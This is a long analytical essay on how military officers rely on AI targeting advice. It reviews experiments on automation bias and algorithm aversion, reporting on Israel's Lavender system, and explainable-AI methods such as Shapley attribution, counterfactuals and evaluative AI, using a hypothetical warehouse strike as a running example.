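People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still outperforms them. Dobos and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst and others on this effect. According to research cited in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), people who are sure of their own ability tend to reject automated advice without good reason, while people who doubt themselves may keep relying on a poor system and blame themselves for its errors. Officers train for years to trust their own judgement, so they may be especially prone to rejecting advice. High stakes also seem to make rejection more likely, and Shereshevsky complains that legal and ethical writing on targeting largely overlooks this.

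Too little trust in automated advice can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

One headquarters can easily trust automated advice too much in some cases and too little in others, and the two errors do not cancel out. Its staff might accept false reports of missile launchers because they expect to find launchers, and dismiss correct warnings about a nearby clinic because the last two such warnings were false.

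### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest study, a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had seven or ten seconds, and part of the aircraft was often hidden. In most trials they then received a second opinion from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

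People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to relying on it, those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make soldiers trust AI too much, although the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not test training. The result for people with the most knowledge and experience is also less certain, because only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly. A high score therefore depended mainly on the experience and familiarity that people reported.

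Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main results come from the easier trials, in which participants could work out the right answer from the picture.

| | West Point cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
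| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Algorithm aversion" | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

On these figures, cadets resisted bad advice better than civilians did, and that finding holds up reasonably well. The other finding, that both groups rejected good advice in nearly half of all trials, almost certainly does not hold up.

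Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals in their table are too high for that. Each cadet completed five easy trials, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easy trials with AI advice of any kind. The AI was right or wrong at random on a question with two answers, so it should have contradicted the cadet in only about half of those trials, yet the table has 516.

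The paper seems to count as "aversion" every trial in which the AI was right and the cadet's answer stayed the same, even if the cadet had already been right. Roughly 258 of the 516 trials would have had correct advice. Cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice rounds, so at that rate their first answer would have been wrong in about 60 of those 258. They could have rejected a correction only in those 60 trials, yet the paper counts 229 cases of aversion. The timed trials were harder than the practice rounds, but even cadets who guessed at random would have needed correcting only about 129 times. The 45% figure therefore doesn't measure distrust, and the paper's conclusion that aversion was much more common than automation bias is unsupported.

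The same problem makes automation bias look rarer than it is. The 3.9% figure comes from dividing the cadets' 20 errors by all 516 trials, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Dividing by only the roughly 258 trials with wrong advice gives about 8% for cadets, and the same calculation gives 18% for civilians. These results are very close to Kahn and colleagues' adjusted estimates of 8.3% and 18.2%. Those are the figures to use because they are based only on trials with wrong advice.

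The reason the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues credit West Point's training but accept that they cannot prove it. The gap remained after they adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. However, background in AI had no measurable effect of its own, which weakens the view that education about AI made the difference. The civilians also came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Fewer than half of the cadets who received the invitation completed the survey.

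Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Civilians hardly responded to the description. The "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the untested one, so the cadets' reliance looked calibrated, but they were responding to a claim about quality rather than to actual quality. Outside a laboratory, it would be sensible to rely more on a tested adviser, but a manufacturer's sales claims might have the same effect as real testing.

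### A replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, comes closer to real targeting. The team recreated the interface and functions of a decision-support system that a military uses, and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants received information from either the system or human intelligence officers, then decided whether to approve strikes.

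Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from people, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. When the researchers gave them more detailed information, the gap disappeared. Shereshevsky reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. Schneier (2026), a security technologist, reprinted the abstract in *AI for Military Support*. A commenter there who had read the full paper said that the second experiment showed participants three pieces of source data, and that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes.

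These results count against the claim that soldiers automatically defer to machines. They do not show that the soldiers relied on the system by the right amount, because they only compare responses to two sources of advice. Suppose participants approved 70% of the strikes that human officers recommended and 60% of those that the system recommended. That would look like algorithm aversion, but if only 40% of the strikes each source recommended were justified, participants trusted both sources too much. To detect automation bias in the full sense, researchers need cases where they know the advice is wrong.

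The source data may have raised the approval rate by helping participants tell good recommendations from bad ones, as the paper's reference to "more thoughtful evaluations" suggests, or by making every recommendation more persuasive. The higher rate is consistent with both. Experiments outside the military have found that explanations do not reliably help people reject bad advice.

### When soldiers can see for themselves

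Dobos and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each trainee played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger appeared carrying either a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera or phone, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those an AI object detector produces, and some of those labels were wrong.

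The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. Without them, the trainees made mistakes. In one series of clips, the published coefficients imply that in the sharper footage trainees decided correctly only about 30% of the time when the stranger carried a camera, compared with about 90% when he carried a rifle. Correct labels do not seem to have helped them with the cameras.

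One likely reason is that the researchers had warned participants that labels could be wrong. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people prefer what they see with their own eyes to second-hand information. The study had 81 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

How much people trust automated advice may depend partly on whether they can look for themselves. In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues found, in a different kind of experiment, that members of the public trusted an AI's advice about whether to kill too much after seeing images of possible targets only briefly. These participants could check the advice only against a fading memory, while the Australian trainees could keep watching the stranger. Many targeting officers are worse off than either group, because they have nothing to look at when the advice is a score calculated from phone records.

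### What senior officers say they trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the American armed forces will draw their generals and admirals from this group. In a conjoint experiment, every officer rated nine versions of an AI technology in a large war. The versions varied at random in nine features, including purpose, precision, degree of autonomy, civilian deaths and regulation, so that Lushenko could estimate how much each feature affected the ratings.

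Average trust, on a scale from zero to one, was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Civilian deaths affected trust most, lowering it to 0.47 when they were highest. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

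These officers seem unlikely to defer to a machine without thinking, but they never received advice to accept or reject. They rated a technology from a description that included how many civilians it would kill, which a commander does not know when a recommendation arrives. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decision-making, but the scenario described Army forces using a new technology in battle, and the link between the two is an assumption.

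Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may approve the use of these tools without trusting them. An officer might approve a strike despite serious doubts about the software, because the commander has ordered its use or because rejecting the nominated target means writing a report.

### Twenty seconds

The experiments are hard to reconcile with the reports about Lavender, a system that Israeli officers told +972 Magazine they hardly questioned. The source who spent about 20 seconds on each target reportedly used the time mainly to confirm that the person was a man. That check would catch some mistakes, but it could not show whether the man was a militant. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* summarises the same investigation and describes personnel who ignored the system's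 10% error rate. If that rate held across the 37,000 people reportedly marked, about 3,700 of them were marked wrongly.

Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made within seconds were probably incorrect. They cite a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024 and argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept under their rules of engagement. The NZ Herald reports that Lavender gives a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group. It also reports that an intelligence analyst vets recommendations from the military's targeting algorithms, and a senior officer then adds those that pass to a target bank.

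Neither point shows how long anyone spent on a name. A vetting step can take an hour or 20 seconds, and a commander's choice of threshold does not determine how carefully a junior officer reads the file. The officers who spoke to +972 were anonymous and may not have been typical, and the military has an obvious interest in describing its procedures rather than its lapses. The public evidence supports the claim that some officers approved some targets very quickly during the first weeks of the war, but it does not show how common this was.

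The argument about thresholds changes what a quick approval would mean. If commanders knew that a tenth of the names were wrong, accepted this, and told officers not to check further, an officer who approved a name in 20 seconds would be carrying out a policy and might not trust the software at all. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point in general terms. If standing procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, they argue, the fault lies with the organisation and not with a bias in the individual operator. No experiment on individual soldiers could detect such a fault.

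### What the laboratory leaves out

Repetition is probably the most important difference. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and included ten aircraft. Automation bias tends to grow over long runs of correct advice, so a reviewer may behave differently after three weeks of 12-hour shifts than on the first day with a system. Tired people also have even more reason to skip a check that usually finds nothing. At 20 seconds each, a single officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and no published experiment comes close to that workload.

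Participants in these studies also decided alone, without a superior who wanted a particular answer. In a headquarters, junior officers usually know whether their commander wants more targets or fewer mistakes. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that people have less opportunity to deliberate when an organisation measures success by the speed and scale of its targeting. Commanders can also use their rank to encourage scrutiny, for example by regularly asking "How do we know?"

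Military personnel also face pressure from groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to suppress doubts for the sake of agreement. In response to the British inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Ministry of Defence published a handbook in 2018, *The Good Operation*, which warns against groupthink and explains how to offer a "reasonable challenge" to a plan. Shared software may make such a challenge harder, because a captain who questions its estimate disagrees with everyone who relied on it rather than with one colleague.

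Participants may take less care in a survey than they would in war because no one dies, or they may take more because they know researchers are watching, as one of Schneier's readers suggested. If vengeful participants approved more strikes in a calm experiment, soldiers who have just lost friends may approve even more, whatever the source of the recommendation. An observer could easily mistake their willingness to strike for trust in the software.

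The experiments and the reports from Gaza can both be right. On present evidence, officers do not inherently defer to software, and a rested officer who has time and something to check its advice against will often resist it. There is much less reason to be confident that a tired officer with a quota and an unexplained score will do the same.

### Approval rates and deliberation

Even a perfect measurement of how often officers accept advice would not show whether they deliberate. If 950 of 1,000 nominations are sound, a careful reviewer who finds every error approves 950. A lazy reviewer who rejects 50 at random to look conscientious also approves 950, but about 47 of those are wrong.

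A headquarters could tell these reviewers apart by including nominations it knows to be false, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons. This would measure calibrated reliance fairly well, but not deliberation. An officer can correctly confirm that there is a launcher in the yard without asking whether the attack is worth it, or whether waiting until morning would spare the family next door. The West Point study did not measure deliberation of this kind either, because its aircraft were either friendly or hostile and participants had nothing else to weigh.

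Rejecting a machine's advice is no better evidence of deliberation than accepting it, because an officer who rejects every recommendation on principle has weighed as little as one who approves them all. To study deliberation directly, researchers would have to ask participants which considerations they noticed, what alternatives they thought about and what would have changed their minds, and then vary the facts to see whether their decisions changed accordingly.

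The time an officer spends on a case is slightly more informative, but only when it is short. An officer can't consider much about a stranger's life in twenty seconds. An officer who had the file open for an hour may have studied it closely or been on the phone about something else.

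## What must an explanation contain for deliberation to be possible?

Suppose a decision-support system labels a warehouse on the edge of a town an ammunition store and gives it a score of 0.87. Even a rested officer with plenty of time cannot weigh the score without an explanation. Developers often respond with explainable AI, a family of methods that attach an explanation to a model's output. Such a method can work as intended and still give the officer little to deliberate about, because it explains how the software produced the score, while the officer has to make a decision about the warehouse.

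### Three questions about one score

An officer who sees the 0.87 may want to know how the model produced it, why the warehouse is likely to hold ammunition, or why attacking it would be justified. A good answer to one may not help with the others. A model might score a building highly because it stands beside a main road, which would accurately explain the score but be a poor reason to believe the label. Even if the warehouse does hold ammunition, attacking it could be wrong because a crowded clinic shares one of its walls.

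*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) uses "explanation" only for the actual reasons behind a decision and "justification" for good reasons, and warns against designing explanations to win people's trust. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) says that a justification need not describe how anyone reached the decision.

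"Justification" has two meanings here. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London quotes the computer scientist William Swartout, who says a justification shows that a system's actions are reasonable by the principles of its field. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), a paper on law, says a justification should show that a decision is "right" and "just". Good intelligence grounds for calling the building an ammunition store might meet Swartout's definition, but a commander needs more before bombing it.

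To deliberate, a commander always needs grounds for believing the label and grounds for or against acting on it, because those are the reasons a commander weighs. An account of the model's workings is necessary only in some cases, where it helps the commander judge whether the label is true. These include cases where nobody can check the output against anything else, conditions have changed since training, the commander disagrees with the output, or the commander has separate information and must avoid counting one report twice.

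### Dividing the score among its inputs

Feature attribution divides a model's score among its inputs. A common method uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For the warehouse, the display might start from a base score of 0.20, the average for all buildings in the area. It might then add 0.35 for truck traffic at night, 0.22 for radio emissions and 0.10 for an existing database label, "military storage", for a total of 0.87.

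To calculate these figures, the method starts with a model that knows nothing about the building and reveals the inputs one at a time, noting how much each one changes the score. It repeats this for every possible order of inputs and averages the results:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of input i, n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the model's average score when it knows only those inputs. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. These invented scores would produce the display above:

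| Inputs the model knows | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Traffic | 0.65 |
| Radio | 0.52 |
| Label | 0.30 |
| Traffic and radio | 0.77 |
| Traffic and label | 0.75 |
| Radio and label | 0.62 |
| All three | 0.87 |

Traffic adds 0.45 if the model receives it before the radio emissions but only 0.25 if it receives it afterwards, because the two are partly overlapping evidence of a busy military site. Each case occurs in three of the six possible orders, so traffic's average contribution is 0.35.

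Without the traffic data, the score would fall by 0.25, to 0.62. An officer who discovered that the data were worthless might instead subtract 0.35 and expect a score of 0.52. Telling the system that there were no trucks might change the score by a different amount again, since an absence of trucks is also information.

The attribution is complete in the sense that its parts add up exactly to the score. But suppose the database label is six years old, from when the army rented the building. An aid agency has since begun night deliveries in the district, and its lorries would look the same from above. Nobody has asked the agency whether it uses this warehouse, or checked whether anyone sleeps there. The display shows none of this, although every number on it is correct.

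The numbers also depend on what the system compares the warehouse with. If it used known aid depots instead of all buildings, traffic would contribute almost nothing, because the depots have night traffic too. An attribution also doesn't show why the model learned to treat traffic as important. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* borrows the philosopher Anders Søgaard's distinction between inference opacity, when experts cannot say why an input leads to an output, and training opacity, when they cannot say how the training data shaped the model. Attribution reduces only inference opacity. Every warehouse in the training data might have come from a region without aid convoys, and the officer could not tell this from the 0.35.

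An attribution is an average over imagined cases, so *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy*, a review of software that recommends doses of a blood thinner, overstates when it says that attribution tools show doctors "exactly which factors" led to each dose. Attribution is still useful for deciding what to check first. For example, an analyst who sees that lorry traffic contributed most has a good reason to find out whose lorries they are.

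### The smallest change that alters the advice

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the inputs that would have altered the output. If x is the actual set of inputs and x′ an altered one, the method looks for the x′ that achieves

minimum d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) < t

where f is the model's score, t is the score a building needs for nomination, and d measures how different the two sets of inputs are. Suppose the threshold is 0.70 and the only permitted change is to remove one input. Without the label the warehouse would score 0.77, and without the radio emissions 0.75, so the system would still nominate it. Without the traffic it would score 0.62 and drop off the list. The explanation would therefore read, "Without the traffic data, this building would not have been nominated."

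This probably helps the officer more than the attribution does, because it identifies the one input on which the nomination depends. But if a method can also change inputs by degrees, someone has to decide whether ten fewer lorries a night is a smaller change than one silent radio, and different choices of d will produce different explanations. A counterfactual also describes a change in the advice, not in the building, so if the warehouse holds shells, they will still be there when the lorries stop.

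An explanation may also leave unclear how a fact affected the advice. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical hiring system that would have recommended an applicant if her mother had not bribed a university to admit her. The bribe might count against the applicant, or it might only cancel the credit she would otherwise get for her degree.

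Similarly, a targeting system might report that it would have nominated the warehouse if the aid agency had not filed a notice. If the system used the notice only as an innocent explanation for the lorries, an intercepted call about shells could reasonably lead it to nominate the warehouse after all. If it used the notice as evidence that aid workers are inside, the notice would still be a reason not to attack, even after the call.

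### Similar cases and stated uncertainty

A system can also support its advice with past cases. *Explanation Ontology* (2020), a classification of explanation types, says that such explanations answer the question, "To what other situations has this recommendation been applied?" A simple version finds the k past buildings most similar to the warehouse and calculates the share that held ammunition:

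p = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₖ) / k

where each y is 1 if the building held ammunition and 0 if it did not. If 17 of the 20 most similar buildings did, the share is 85%.

Cases are easy to understand, and an analyst can open them and look for differences. The three buildings that did not hold ammunition may be the most useful cases, especially if all three were food depots. But the system measures similarity only by the inputs it has, and the 85% is only as reliable as the checks behind it. If analysts confirmed the contents only of buildings that exploded when hit, the sample leaves out most of the mistakes. *Explanation Ontology* describes past cases as a way to provide "compelling support" for a system's conclusions. For deliberation, the system should select cases by similarity alone, whether or not they support its advice.

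The score of 0.87 may itself look like a statement of uncertainty, but it is one only if the system is well calibrated, which means that

P(ammunition | score = s) = s

If the system is well calibrated, about 87 of every hundred buildings that score 0.87 should hold ammunition. Developers can test this on past cases, but the result may not hold elsewhere. The base score of 0.20 means that about one building in five held ammunition where the developers tested the system. Suppose officers use it in a district where only one in twenty does. Even if ammunition stores and other buildings look the same as they did in the tests, a score of 0.87 now corresponds to a probability of about 58%. If aid lorries have made the other buildings look more like ammunition stores, the probability is lower still.

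Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, give the example of a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. If it was trained on Houston, it would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape is different. They also suggest that a display should report unrest "in 90% of cases where indicators X, Y, and Z were observed" rather than simply predict a 90% chance of an uprising. The commander can then ask whether the present case resembles the earlier ones.

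They add that more data cannot remove every uncertainty. Someone who flips a fair coin a thousand times will know the odds well but still be unable to predict the next flip. An enemy commander's next move may be partly unpredictable in the same way, but somebody can learn more about what is in a warehouse by going to look or watching for another night. A display that separated these two kinds of uncertainty would help a commander decide whether waiting is worthwhile.

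### What a commander needs to see

The definition of deliberation suggests what an explanation should contain. To weigh reasons, a commander needs to know where the evidence came from, how old it is, whether several items share one origin, how often the system is wrong under present conditions, and what evidence points the other way. To weigh options, the commander needs to know which ones the software or staff have excluded. To change his or her mind for good reasons, the commander also needs to know what finding would count against the advice.

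| What the commander needs | What it might show about the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Sources and their dates | The traffic data are from last week, but the label is six years old |
| Shared origins of evidence | The radio report and the label both go back to the same listening post |
| Error rates under present conditions | Nobody has tested the system since aid deliveries began |
| Evidence against | There are no guards, and the doors stand open during the day |
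| Options excluded | The system left out watching for two more nights and striking the road outside the town |
| What would change the advice | Proof that the lorries belong to the aid agency |

Most of this does not require anyone to look inside the model. Dates, origins and error rates come from good records and testing, and an analyst can look for contrary evidence without knowing anything about neural networks. These requirements are therefore easier to meet than a demand to explain a deep network, although tracing origins through a system with 179 data sources would still be a lot of work. Probasco and colleagues want commanders to ask similar questions about how developers collected the data, how often they update it and what irregularities it contains. Those questions mainly concern the decision to deploy a system, but a six-year-old label can make a single nomination unsound even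 when that decision was justified.

A display can list the standard checks and leave a visible blank beside any that staff have not made, such as whether people sleep in the building, but it cannot list everything that nobody checked. A commander cannot determine from the list whether destroying the ammunition would be worth the expected harm, and the 0.87 concerns only what is in the warehouse.

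### Evidence instead of recommendations

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that decision-support systems should usually stop giving recommendations when the stakes are high. He compares two friends. Bluster always announces an answer and then defends it. Prudence asks what you propose and gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. Miller criticises current systems for behaving like Bluster and proposes "evaluative AI", which would behave like Prudence. An officer could ask such a system for the evidence for and against a building being an ammunition store, an aid depot or an ordinary warehouse.

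*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind, with a demonstration on images of possible skin cancers. It uses a measure called weight of evidence, which in its comparative form is

W = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | h′) ]

where e is a piece of evidence, and h and h′ are two competing hypotheses. Suppose lorries come at night to 80% of ammunition stores, 80% of aid depots and 10% of ordinary warehouses. They are then eight times as likely at an ammunition store as at an ordinary warehouse, which gives a weight of 3 with logarithms to base 2. Between an ammunition store and an aid depot, the weight is zero. The attribution of 0.35 could not have told the officer that the lorries are strong evidence against one alternative and no evidence at all against the other.

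Miller supports the proposal with research on how experts decide. In a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly reached a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A system that lists only the evidence for its recommendation makes it harder to look for evidence against it.

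Miller's proposal covers part of the list above. It supplies evidence against and lets the commander choose which options to examine, but it does not show dates or shared origins unless a designer adds them. Miller also lets the system filter out unlikely hypotheses. If it filtered out "aid depot", the officer would be back in Talbert's triage trap. In Miller's assessment, neither evaluative AI nor any of the four other approaches he reviews helps people judge how much an outcome matters to those it affects. That judgement is a large part of deciding whether an attack is justified.

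Miller accepts that evaluative AI suits infrequent decisions where people have time to explore, that it would probably demand more mental effort, and that people may ignore the evidence. The last worry is serious because *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that the approach did not improve decisions in its experiment.

### Reasons an officer can dispute

Baum and colleagues keep the recommendation but want the system to give reasons for it. In their main example, a manager named Herbert ranks an applicant named April among the best three, and a generally reliable hiring system does not. The system's ranking may reflect something Herbert missed, or it may reflect bias against Black women. Without the reasons Herbert cannot tell which, so they argue that whatever he decides is arbitrary. They also think he is not fully responsible for the result, because he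 cannot know whether he is rejecting a weaker candidate or discriminating against a good one. An officer who approves the strike on the warehouse may likewise be unable to tell whether it will destroy ammunition or food.

"Arbitrary" is too strong a word when the system has a clearly better record than the officer on such buildings. Baum and colleagues concede this in a footnote, but reply that the two records may be equally good or impossible to establish.

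They want explanations to state the considerations that actually influenced the system, including mistaken ones, and how much weight each carried. This would let an officer distinguish a disagreement about facts from a disagreement about what the facts show. If the system relies on the old label and the officer knows that the army left years ago, the disagreement is about a fact that someone can check. If the officer agrees that the lorries come at night but thinks they carry flour, checking their movements again will not help. The officer needs evidence that favours one interpretation over the other, such as the agency's delivery schedule.

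Baum and colleagues use a system's "reasons" to mean information that played a certain role in producing its output, without suggesting that the system is aware of anything. They admit that a neural network may contain no steps that people could recognise as reasoning. In that case, they suggest building a simpler system that gives roughly the same advice in similar cases and taking the reasons from it.

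### Explanations added afterwards

Rudin objects to this kind of substitute. If a simpler model matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original, so any useful substitute must be wrong somewhere. A substitute that agrees with the original 90% of the time misdescribes it in the other 10% of cases, and the user does not know which cases those are. Even a substitute that always gives the same answer may do so for different reasons. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record. Because both are correlated with race in American data, a substitute could reproduce most of the model's predictions with a rule about race the original never used. That substitute would not be a faithful explanation, because a faithful explanation states what actually produced the output.

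In another example, an image model labels a photograph of a dog. A heat map shows which parts of the picture the model used as evidence for "Siberian husky", but the map for "transverse flute" looks almost the same, so neither shows why the model chose one label over the other. Rudin proposes calling such results "summaries of predictions". The term also suits Shapley values, which are computed from the original model but summarise its behaviour over many imagined inputs.

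Her remedy is to build models simple enough for people to read. She denies that this usually makes them less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to interpret the results helped her team correct the data and improve the predictions significantly. She also reports that a three-rule model using age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system with more than 130 inputs. Her case is strongest for tables of meaningful data, and she accepts that interpretability is harder to achieve, and even to define, for images.

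The warehouse involves both. A deep network may be the only practical way to find lorries in drone footage, but an analyst can check its detections against the footage. A short, readable formula could then combine the traffic, radio emissions and label into a score. The formula would show what the score leaves out, though not that the label is six years old. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know that COMPAS does not account for how serious the current crime is, which they could see at once in a readable model. An officer reading the formula could likewise see that it leaves out aid deliveries.

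### Accuracy before explanation

London doubts that people need to understand how a tool works before relying on it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which recounts London's examples, adds that researchers still cannot explain why lithium stabilises mood. London argues, in a passage quoted in *Putting explainable AI in context*, that causal knowledge in medicine is often fragmentary, so careful testing of whether a treatment works matters most. He warns that patients suffer when people value explanations above such testing.

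This is a good argument against always demanding an explanation of how the model works. It also supports including error rates in the list, since they come from the testing London wants. *Stop comparing spells*, a 2026 defence of reasoning about mechanisms in medicine, replies that a black box trained on one population may fail badly in another, and that nobody may notice until it has harmed someone. This is why the list specifies error rates under present conditions.

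A doctor who prescribes lithium without knowing how it works still knows the side effects, the alternatives and what the patient wants, and can stop the treatment if it does harm. An officer who is given only a score of 0.87 has much less to base a decision on, however well the developers tested the model.

### Explanations in battle

Both the ICRC and the US Department of Defense have named explainability as a factor in the responsible military use of AI. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues against making it a basic requirement. He points out that many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and that a missile that homes in on radar signals does not need to be explainable in this sense. Explanations of opaque systems mainly help the engineers who design and repair them. Soldiers in combat do not have time for a long explanation, and a short one will probably leave out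 subtle factors that matter.

Wood also thinks that explanations can make forces careless. Commanders may assume that anyone with general training can operate any system that explains itself, and explainability may become a "check box" for permission to use a system. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, for example, and could describe each to a stranger. But a stranger who learned that Buddy sniffs faster near food would still need to know how fast Buddy normally sniffs.

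These arguments work best for autonomous weapons and for people who must decide within seconds whether to stop one. Staff planning a strike on a warehouse may have days. Wood also mostly discusses explanations that help people predict what a machine will do. Somebody who knew the targeting system as well as Wood knows Buddy would still need to find out how old the label was, because that is a fact about the evidence, not about how the system behaves.

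His warning about check boxes applies to the list of requirements too. A busy officer could fill in all six lines in a minute and write "none found" beside "evidence against". For that entry to be worth reading, the officer would have to record who looked, where and for how long.

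## Do explanations and forced reflection improve decisions?

An officer can receive a complete explanation and still approve a strike without reading it. Researchers have therefore tested how people use AI advice that comes with an explanation, and whether making them think before they accept the advice improves their decisions. Most participants were members of the public who did short online tasks for a few dollars.

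Such experiments can measure trust (how confident people feel and how readily they accept the advice), accuracy (how often their final answers are right), or whether people weigh the reasons for and against an answer before choosing it. Trust can rise while accuracy stays the same, and people can become more accurate without weighing reasons if they copy a system that is better than they are. Nearly all the experiments measured trust and accuracy, on tasks with a right answer. Whether destroying an ammunition store is worth the risk to the family next door can't be scored that way, so the results mostly concern the officer's judgement of the label rather than of the attack.

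### Explanations that persuade

By 2020 many papers had reported that explanations improved decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one of them, people sorting real hotel reviews from fake ones were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with AI help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people accept more of the AI's answers, including blind trust, would have raised their scores.

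Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases or a short argument. On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82% and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88%.

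The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The book reviews were a partial exception in that explanations did not make people worse at catching the AI's mistakes, perhaps because most of those mistakes were easy to see.

### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. Across five studies, 731 participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions it also highlighted its path, and when it was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

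The highlighted path made people accept fewer wrong answers in the largest mazes, but had no clear effect in small and medium ones. Following the path is much quicker than searching a large maze, but it saves little effort in a small one. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") worked no better than no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

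An explanation helps when it lets people verify the advice with less effort than solving the problem themselves. Suppose an analyst must watch 40 minutes of drone footage to judge whether a warehouse holds ammunition. The software nominates 50 warehouses in an eight-hour shift, 10% of them wrongly, and a proper check always finds the error.

| What the display adds to the score | Time to check one nomination | Nominations checked in a shift | Checking time per error found |
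|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 minutes | 12 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| A breakdown of the score by input | 42 minutes | 11 | 7 hours |
| Links to 12 one-minute clips | 12 minutes | 40 | 2 hours |
| A dated photograph of the open crates | 3 minutes | 50 | 30 minutes |

The last column is the time for one check divided by the error rate. The breakdown takes two minutes to read, and the analyst still has to watch the same footage unless the breakdown shows where to look first. If the software improves until only 1% of its nominations are wrong, finding one error takes five hours even with the photographs, and 70 hours with the breakdown. An analyst who stops checking at that point may be making a reasonable choice about effort, but the people in a wrongly nominated building would bear the consequences.

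This account also fits the beer reviews. Participants needed only about 17 seconds for each review, and highlighting a phrase could not save them much time because a sentence without highlighting might reverse the verdict. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues more generally that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification with any kind of explanation.

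Mazes suit the account unusually well because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A wrong label on a warehouse might instead come with a clear photograph of crates, which would not show that they hold flour.

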